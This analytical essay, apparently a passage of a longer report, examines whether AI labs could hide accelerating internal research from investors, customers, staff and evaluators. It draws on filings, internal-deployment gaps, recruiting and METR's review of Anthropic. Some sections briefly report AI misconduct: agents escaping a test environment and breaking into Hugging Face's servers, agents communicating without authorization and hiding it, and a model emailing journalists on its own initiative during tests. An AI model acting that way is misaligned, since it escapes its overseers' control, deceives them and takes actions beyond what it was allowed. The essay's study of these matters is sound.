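Anthropic's registration statement also led to headlines about how much it uses Claude internally. LeMagIT titled its French report on the filing *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude", 2026). In May, Anthropic had put the AI-written share of its approved code at over 80%.

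If the two figures measure the same thing, the human share of the code fell from just under 20% to 10% in five months. Engineers may have written as much code by hand as before while the total nearly doubled. It is also possible that the total stayed the same and engineers handed about half of their remaining work to Claude. A reader would need the total amount of code to tell these cases apart, and even that would not show whether any extra code made research faster.

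Investors may still find the 90% figure useful, because it suggests that Anthropic's own engineers trust the product it sells. It is also safe to publish, since rivals already know from their own models that AI can write most of a lab's code.

### What suppliers reveal

Some information about Anthropic became public through another company's filing. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI lab xAI, went public in June. Augment noted in the week of Anthropic's draft that SpaceX had disclosed in its filing a contract, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, under which Anthropic buys computing power from xAI. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. The contract was public almost five months before Anthropic published its own registration statement.

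This happens because each company decides what is material to its own business. A lab with dozens of suppliers may consider one contract minor, even if the lab is that supplier's most important customer. The lab can ask for confidentiality, but the supplier still has to follow disclosure rules when it sells shares or reports results.

Suppliers' filings also make it harder for a lab to lie. Cape Fear Advisors compares a lab's filing with what its counterparties have already disclosed, so it can spot a commitment that appears in one but not the other. No similar check exists for research speed, because no supplier has to report it.

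Still, the computing figures help outsiders interpret other evidence. Suppose a lab's released models start to improve twice as fast. If its suppliers' filings show that it has also bought far more chips, the extra computing power may explain the faster improvement. If they show only steady growth in purchases, AI doing the research becomes a more likely explanation. Outsiders can make this comparison without the lab's help, although the filings do not show how many chips are for research and how many are for serving customers.

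Some suppliers know more than they publish. The Register, which Tsai also quotes, points out that Anthropic depends on competitors for much of its computing power. A competitor that rents chips to Anthropic can see a jump in demand long before it appears in any company's accounts.

### Reports after the listing

A listed company normally publishes an annual report and three quarterly ones. Anthropic's registration statement already covered the third quarter, so its first regular report should be the annual report for 2026, due by 31 March 2027. Anthropic must keep its risk factors up to date in these reports and announce certain events within four business days, such as signing a major contract outside its ordinary business or replacing its chief executive. The list of events does not include training a much better model or discovering that research has sped up.

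Investors' right to sue over silence is also weaker after the sale. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot use the main rule against misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose the missing fact. They must identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out required information. But section 11 covers such omissions directly, so a lab faces the most legal pressure to disclose when it sells new registered shares, and a lab with plenty of money can delay such a sale.

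Going public makes it harder to share information with a few investors in confidence. Under an SEC rule called Regulation FD, a listed company that gives material information to selected shareholders or analysts generally has to give it to everyone. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, so Anthropic could still brief a large investor before a private sale. But that investor could not lawfully trade the company's shares on the information until it became public. Many funds would rather not receive such information, because they want to remain free to trade.

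### What the filings leave out

Anthropic could complete the largest share offering in history without publishing how it trains its models or what its unreleased models can do. Investors could test Claude Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, and read the system card. Anthropic had partly based its decision about the threshold on its next generation of models, and investors had to rely on the company's own account of those.

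According to Zinner, Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of the missing evidence, written forecasts of how future models would perform, but could not publish it because of Anthropic's redactions.

Anthropic's statement that it has met its threshold therefore gives only a minimum for the acceleration it expects. Anthropic could have made the same statement if it expected to speed up by a factor of four, which would build a hidden lead three times as fast as a doubling would.

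## What selling products reveals, and what a lab can hold back

A lab's investors mostly have to trust what it says about its models' abilities, but its customers can test them. Anyone with an account can give a new Claude or ChatGPT model the same tasks as the old one and publish the comparison, and a rival lab can do this on launch day. A company that sells a model to the public therefore can't hide that model's abilities for long, but it can keep a better one for its own staff.

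### What customers find out

Lockheed's only customer for the F-117 wanted the aircraft kept secret, and no rival manufacturer could buy one and test it with radar. An AI lab sells to millions of people, including some who work for its competitors, and it cannot require them all to hold security clearances.

Some competitors go beyond testing a model and collect its answers to train their own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's defenses, which include protecting reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers. A lab can therefore hide part of how a released model reaches its answers, but competitors can still test how good those answers are.

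Customers also notice when a rival's model is better, and a lab valued at nearly a trillion dollars needs them to keep buying more. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing compared with earlier quarters. He thought the practical quality of the company's models had dropped for a while. People disliked three Opus models in a row, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned problems with how Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data, and claimed that people use less AI in the summer, so model quality was probably only part of the explanation. Still, customers seem to have reacted within a few months. Growth that fast also suggests that a lab can get through a bad quarter without the best model on the market.

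### Using one model and selling another

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns what a model can do around the time of its release, but it is unclear whether labs assess the models they use internally in the same way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that outsiders should care about internal use because what a lab does internally determines which products will exist and when.

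OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). A research method can stay inside a lab for longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 the company got the first results that made it confident it could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

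In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The company said it would wait several months before releasing a model that good at mathematics. Less than three weeks later it launched GPT-5, a different model.

The best-documented gap came before Anthropic released its Mythos-class models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that it first had such models in February. Around February, Anthropic also released the weaker Claude Opus 4.6.

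The public heard about the better model in early April. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) reported that the model had exposed thousands of software vulnerabilities for which no fix existed. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a consortium of technology companies, so that they could repair their software first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) calls this initiative Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as the company's first Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions.

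Anthropic therefore kept the model off the general market for about four months, but stayed quiet about it for only about half that time and then published a great deal. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model card ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model it was not selling. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic said its staff had used Mythos widely late in its development, and that the company reported an average fourfold gain in their productivity. This figure measures productivity per researcher rather than the speed of research, but a lab trying to hide an acceleration would be very unlikely to publish it.

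Project Glasswing looks a little like a special access program, because a small group got access to something dangerous while everyone else had to wait. But its members included Amazon Web Services, whose parent company competes with Anthropic, whereas the Air Force did not lend F-117s to companies that sold their own aircraft.

The delay did not stop Anthropic from raising money either. Investors put in their $65 billion in late May, almost two weeks before Fable 5 came out.

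### How long a growing gap can hide a speed-up

If a lab always releases its models four months after they first work, outsiders see any acceleration in its progress four months late. To hide an acceleration for longer, the lab has to let that delay grow, though the growth needed is surprisingly slow.

Suppose a lab normally releases models three months after they first work. Its research speed doubles, but it keeps improving its products at the old pace. A year later, it is releasing a model that it has had for seven and a half months. After 15 months, the gap reaches nine months. The AI Futures Project guessed that a gap of three to nine months was normal, so an outsider who knew the length of the gap might not notice anything unusual during those 15 months. At the end of them, the lab's internal models would be ahead of its public ones by as much progress as it used to make in 18 months.

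Outsiders usually don't know how long the gap is. They know when Anthropic first had Mythos-class models because Amodei mentioned it eight months later, while defending his safety record on social media.

Charnock and colleagues propose that labs publish benchmark scores for their internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Outsiders would then have at least four dated measurements a year, enough to notice a large change in how fast the models were improving, as long as the tests didn't become too easy. They also suggest that labs report how much of their internal computing goes to unreleased models. They acknowledge that these disclosures could tip off competitors about a new training run long before release, or push them to automate their own research faster. They would therefore have labs share the more sensitive figures only with regulators and with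 outside evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

### Proofs from models that nobody can buy

A lab that withholds a model from sale may still want credit for it. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic got credit this way by publishing mathematics.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane, and he conjectured that this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that the model was internal, and that OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians in advance and published their reactions. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics." Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the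 first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which concerns Hilbert spaces. These spaces can have infinitely many dimensions, but lengths and angles work much as they do in ordinary geometry. A bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule that moves the points of such a space around. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether every such operator must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the one containing only zero. An internal Claude research model constructed an operator that doesn't.

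Anthropic released the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) independently rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three proof checkers, and all three accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, which mattered because mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces.

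A mathematical proof is an unusually good way to advertise a hidden model. Other people can check the proof without using the model, and a weak lab cannot fake a proof. Competitors who read it learn some mathematics but very little about how to train the model that found it. A lab that publishes a proof gives away almost nothing it wanted to sell, unlike Anton and Yao's seller, who has to give away part of an idea to show that the rest is valuable. Competitors mainly learn that a model can find such a proof, which may encourage them to try the same.

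But a proof shows only that the model succeeded at least once. It doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power the attempt took or how much the staff helped. (In Anthropic's case, researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.) It also doesn't show when the model could first do it, because a lab can announce a result immediately or save it for a better moment.

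Without that date, outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The two announcements came just over six months apart, but they came from different labs and concerned different problems. Even two results from one lab would be hard to compare, because the lab might have used a hundred times as much computing power on the second.

A model can work out and check an idea for a proof straight away, but in AI research it may need thousands of chips and several weeks to find out whether an idea for a better training method works. So if a lab's model can settle a famous problem in mathematics, it probably helps the lab's own researchers a good deal, but outsiders can't tell from the proof whether research there is running 20% faster or three times as fast.

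### Whether competition forces a lab to release

People usually argue that labs cannot hold models back for long because a rival will take their customers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from frontier labs or universities. One of them, a startup founder, said secret models are less likely than people think, because "holding a model back is expensive" and labs have to show investors revenue growth.

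Most of the others were less sure. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more qualified answers. The reasons people gave are more useful than the count, since the group was small and the 157 researchers who turned down or ignored the invitation may have thought differently.

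In 12 interviews, researchers said that releasing a model that excels at AI research would help competitors. An ordinary company doesn't mind if its rivals buy its product, but a lab that sells such a model may be selling it to the labs it is racing against. One participant expected labs to train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

The shortage of computing power came up in ten interviews. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is right, a lab would be better off serving customers only if they paid more than $1 million for the same computing power. The shortage probably explains less about why labs hold back models than this suggests, because a lab has to serve its customers with some model anyway. Releasing a better one takes extra computing power only if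 it needs more per use or attracts more use.

The sales a lab loses by delaying a model can be modest compared with the money it raises from investors. In May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $3.9 billion a month. If a Mythos-class model would have raised that by a quarter, four months of delay cost about $4 billion, a small fraction of what investors put in that May. The cost could be much higher if customers switch to a rival during the delay and stay with it.

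Whether customers switch to a rival depends on what the rival offers, so competition only forces a lab to sell something about as good as its rivals' best models, which may be well short of its own best. A lab that is far ahead can keep selling an older model and hold back the next one until a rival catches up. The pressure to release is therefore weakest on the lab whose research has accelerated most, which is the lab outsiders would most want to know about.

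But the leading lab can't be sure it is ahead, because its rivals have unreleased models too. If it waits too long, a rival may launch first and get the credit. In October, Constantin reports, Anthropic said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after the first Mythos-class models existed. Anthropic had held its model back from general sale for about half of that time. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

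### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back again. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

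The six-week delay in Johnson's headline applied instead to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted this and that the time would go into protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment.

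Pausing releases widens a lab's hidden lead, the gap between what it has and what it sells. Starting the next model later, or keeping staff from using a model that could help them, slows the lab itself. Anthropic did all three at once, so the announcement was not a sign that it was building a secret advantage. But a lab that wanted one could pause only its releases and give the same safety reasons, and its customers could not tell the difference.

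Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. At the public offering's valuation, that is about $105 billion, far more than the company could plausibly lose in six weeks of sales. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have taken the delay as a hint that the next model would be very powerful. Still, the episode counts against the idea that shareholders will punish a lab for every delay.

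It is also some evidence that a lab can slow down without waiting for its competitors. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company would not pace its progress alone. Amodei clearly sees a commercial disadvantage in slowing down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued in September that labs that slowed down together could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

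He now also wants a law that would make labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. With a 90-day wait, the public could find out about such a model before the lab used it for any research, but only if the lab released it or reported on it during that time.

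## What recruiting and keeping staff gives away

A lab can hide its best model from customers but not from the engineers who build it. Those engineers have to agree to join, usually after hearing something about the work, and they can leave for a rival. The Manhattan Project needed far more people than Anthropic or OpenAI does, yet most of them did not know what they were making.

### Physicists in wartime

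Physicists began keeping secrets before the Army took over the project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, refugee scientists proposed in 1939 that their colleagues in the United States stop publishing on uranium fission. The Americans declined at first, but most agreed after war broke out in Europe. A physicist who kept quiet lost little, because others in the field weren't publishing either.

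In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

Scientists did much of the recruiting. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, visited universities to ask people to move to a remote mesa in New Mexico for the rest of the war. He could tell them little about the job, but they knew him or trusted someone who did, and many feared that Germany was ahead. So he didn't have to show them results, as a company competing for staff in peacetime might have to.

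The Army investigated recruits before clearing them to see secrets, but it often accepted security risks to get talented people. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist causes, and his wife and brother had been party members. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer concluded that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. General Groves ordered his clearance the next month anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project."

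### Working without knowing the purpose

The project's rules allowed workers only the information they needed for their own jobs. Managers organized people into small teams that could not discuss one another's work, a system known as compartmentalization. They also divided up the blueprints for the plants and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. An operator at Oak Ridge could spend months keeping a needle on a dial within its limits without knowing that the machine was separating uranium.

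Life magazine estimated in 1945 that only a few dozen people had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. That estimate is probably too low, since Oppenheimer let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss the bomb at weekly meetings. But even if the true number was 5,000, that would have been only about 4% of the 120,000 workers the War Department counted in early 1945.

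The other 96% could still talk about the housing, the wages and the enormous plants, so the project's existence became harder to hide as the Army hired more people. Their talk started the rumors that reached Congress.

Compartments also slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project's scientists could have realized eighteen months earlier that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, if the people who each knew half of the answer had talked to each other. Nobody can check this, and Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics. Edward Condon, another physicist, complained that the rules meant working "with three hands tied behind your back" and left Los Alamos after a month.

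Richard Feynman gave a more concrete example in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The young technicians who ran the laboratory's calculating machines solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, which is nine times as fast. They also had more practice and better methods by then, but Feynman thought the methods improved largely because the technicians understood the purpose of their work.

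Investigators found no evidence that Germany had spied on the project during the war, but Soviet agents got much of the technical knowledge behind the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team. Compartmentalization does little to stop someone like Fuchs, who needed the secrets to do his job.

### Why AI researchers want to publish

An AI researcher who dislikes a lab's rules can usually find another well-paid job. Researchers may prefer a lab that allows publishing, partly because papers show other employers what they can do. After five years of secret work, an excellent researcher may look to those employers much like an ordinary one. Investors may likewise struggle to tell whether a lab's secret work is excellent or ordinary.

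In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure what the freedom to publish is worth to scientists. He asked biologists leaving postdoctoral posts about all their job offers and compared the offers made to the same person. Employers that encouraged publishing offered the same biologist roughly a quarter less pay than those that didn't. Comparing different people hid this trade-off, because the best biologists got both higher pay and more freedom.

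If AI researchers felt the same way, a lab that banned publishing would have to pay them about a third more. A lab that spends $3 billion a year on researchers would need another $1 billion. Anthropic's computing bills are far larger, so it could probably afford this. Tastes also vary. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach's *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014) surveyed PhD students and found that most wanted to publish, but some would give it up for little or no extra pay.

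In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in an email to the others that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes," according to the full text in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Elon Musk, another founder, replied "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange after Musk sued it. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk's complaint accused the company of becoming a closed subsidiary of Microsoft.

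OpenAI needed openness to recruit in 2016 because it was new and had no product. In December 2015 Sam Altman had warned Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A famous lab with plenty of money depends less on publication to attract people, and the labs have become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers for six months. One former researcher there said that being unable to publish was a career killer.

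Labs lose some staff by restricting what they can publish. Miles Brundage, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for very advanced AI, cited limits on publishing as one reason for leaving in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. But the kind of papers he wanted to publish rarely reveal how fast a lab is progressing, and a lab can let its staff publish old methods while keeping the newest ones secret.

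### Paying people in shares

Labs pay their staff partly in shares, so recruits, like investors, have to judge what the company is worth. Suppose a lab grants its staff $5 billion of shares a year, valued at the price investors would pay, but secret progress makes the company worth twice as much, so the shares are really worth $10 billion. If the lab revealed its progress and the share price doubled, it could offer the same pay with half as many shares. Secrecy therefore costs the existing owners $5 billion a year, almost half of what a similar secret would have cost OpenAI's owners in the November funding round.

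A lab can partly avoid this problem by telling senior recruits more in confidence, late in the hiring process. But each candidate who then turns down the job goes back to a rival knowing the secret.

Shares also give current employees a reason to keep quiet, because a leak that helps competitors can lower the value of their own shares. This incentive works best against leaks of methods. An employee frightened by what the lab is building may care much less about the share price.

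### How knowledge leaves a lab

California courts generally won't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so researchers can move between labs easily. A confidentiality agreement can't make them, or an investor's engineers, forget which experiments failed. Someone who has worked at two labs can also compare how quickly research moves at each, which no benchmark measures directly.

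Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Two days later, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), sources told Semafor that senators from both parties were working on a safety bill motivated largely by his resignation.

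The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer building a bomb. He agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues and did not publish his account of leaving until 1985. Coxon did not have to wait because he was writing in peacetime about a company whose existence and general plans were public.

But Coxon warned the public without giving a measurement. He wrote that progress was "not slowing," which would be true whether a lab was moving at its normal speed or twice as fast. An employee who wanted to convince skeptical outsiders that progress had accelerated would need evidence, such as records of what the internal models had done. A reader made this point in reply to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, and its author became a little more optimistic that such an employee could be believed.

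Most employees may not know their lab's rate of progress. An engineer can tell that a task that used to take a week now takes a day, but not how much faster the whole lab is progressing. Even METR, with internal data and interviews, could not measure Anthropic's rate of progress precisely. A single leaker could more easily reveal that a lab has an impressive internal model than how fast the lab is progressing.

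### A clearance and a contract

Under the US Espionage Act, someone who deliberately gives national defense information to a person not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years, and spying for a foreign government can bring a life sentence. The government can also withdraw a leaker's security clearance, which usually ends their career in secret work.

A company's confidentiality agreement is a contract, so if an employee breaks it, the company can fire the employee, sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure, but it cannot send anyone to prison. Prosecutors can charge someone with stealing trade secrets, which also carries up to ten years in prison. That law could well apply to a researcher who sold a training method to a rival, but it would be much harder to use against someone who told a reporter only that research had doubled in speed.

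Companies can make breaking an agreement expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the dispute. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

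Whistleblower laws don't help much here, because most cover people who report a violation of the law, and speeding up AI research is legal. A newer California law covers some catastrophic risks from AI, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to manage the most serious safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who noticed research speeding up might not be covered.

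Raising money from investors gives staff one useful right. A company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, and a successful tip can earn the employee a share of the penalties. Staff could use this right if a lab falsely told investors that there was no acceleration, but could hardly use it if the lab had just not mentioned one.

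### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact. Around the start of October OpenAI fired Korbak and two of his colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

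OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

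The three gave a very different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

Wang wrote that the company objected to her opening an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. They say she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny giving The Information the material for an article about OpenAI's Astra model. They say the article hurt their own efforts to get labs to agree not to build models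 that people cannot monitor.

Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot share for legal or privacy reasons, and the three researchers naturally describe their own conduct in the best light. Still, if a company fires people for going too far without explaining what the limit was, others will probably become more cautious, whatever the company intended. OpenAI told its staff in a memo that it does not fire people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included giving outside evaluators continued access.

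This matters for research acceleration because METR's estimate for Anthropic depended partly on employees who were willing to answer questions. If staff at another lab think they could lose their jobs for saying too much to an evaluator, evaluators will learn less there, even if the lab officially welcomes them. But disputes with staff are also hard to keep quiet. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the researchers' side was public a week later.

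### Whether AI workers would keep the secret

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers could make an acceleration easier to hide, because a few people could direct thousands of them. Fewer people would then know the secret, and the lab would have less need to impress recruits.

The number of people who know a secret could greatly affect the chance that it leaks. Suppose each person who knows has an independent one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63% if 1,000 people know and 5% if only 50 do.

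But the 50 who remain would understand better than anyone what the lab was doing, and some might find it alarming. If this made each of them ten times as likely to talk, the chance of a leak would rise to 39%. Outsiders would also be more likely to believe a senior researcher who had seen everything than a junior one who had seen a small part.

Timing also weakens the argument, because AI has to become very good at research before it can replace most researchers, and many of them will be using it until then. An engineer who works with a much better model notices the improvement on the first day, whereas a worker at Oak Ridge could run a machine for a year without guessing its purpose. By the time a lab needed only 50 people, hundreds or thousands of current and former employees would already know that its research had been speeding up.

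A lab also needs people who don't do research, and using AI systems as researchers doesn't change that. Directors approve its spending, finance staff pay for its chips, and other companies run many of its data centers. The people who do this work may not know why the lab needs so much computing power.

AI workers may not keep secrets reliably. NPR reports that over the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents communicated with each other without authorization and tried to hide it. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities when it had been told to act boldly and found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its fictional employer. Labs may be able to train this behavior away, but they would have to trust that the training had worked.

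The argument is stronger for the later stages of an acceleration than for the early ones. Once AI does most of the research, the remaining staff will see less of its pace firsthand and will depend on the lab's measurements. Fewer people will then know the rate of progress well enough to reveal it, even if many more know that AI is doing the work.

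## Whether investors are the reason labs reveal research acceleration

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published measurements of how fast their models were improving, which most of their own employees probably did not know. Both had also spent much of the year raising money. They may have published the measurements to help raise it, but they had other possible reasons: safety policies to follow, new laws to obey, rivals to answer, and staff and critics who wanted to know how close AI was to improving itself.

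### METR's review of Anthropic

No law required Anthropic to let outsiders study the speed of its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

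METR's main conclusions addressed whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, because the interval does not capture some problems with the estimate.

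METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included other labs' models. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other labs do. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks.

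METR was less sure of its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and two critics have given reasons to think the share is lower.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun teaching its models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's models didn't speed up that year, so their acceleration in late 2025 could be the result of Anthropic adopting the same technique later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the late 2025 acceleration.

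Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR left out the computing power researchers use for experiments. (METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity.) He uses a model in which

progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles the labor, progress speeds up by 46%. If the lab also doubles its research compute to test the extra ideas, progress becomes twice as fast. AI labor alone then explains slightly less than half of the speed-up. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, because in Tadepalli's account the lab buys the extra compute only because AI has produced more ideas to test.

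Outsiders could see some of this without METR. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's change of pace is visible in the ordinary public index. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from May 2026, had already concluded from public evidence that an acceleration might be starting, but that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it. People who followed the benchmarks could suspect a speed-up about six months before METR reported one, but they needed internal data to judge whether AI was causing it.

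Anthropic kept most of that data private. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. Even the complete version would not have settled the matter, because METR thought much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

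### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that labs should compare their progress by pretraining loss, and OpenAI released its own figures going back to GPT-3.5.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one quarter has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options, which is two for the first model and four for the second. Lower values of loss and perplexity are better.

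Customers can't calculate OpenAI's figures themselves, because the company sells its models only after further training and its test text was code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

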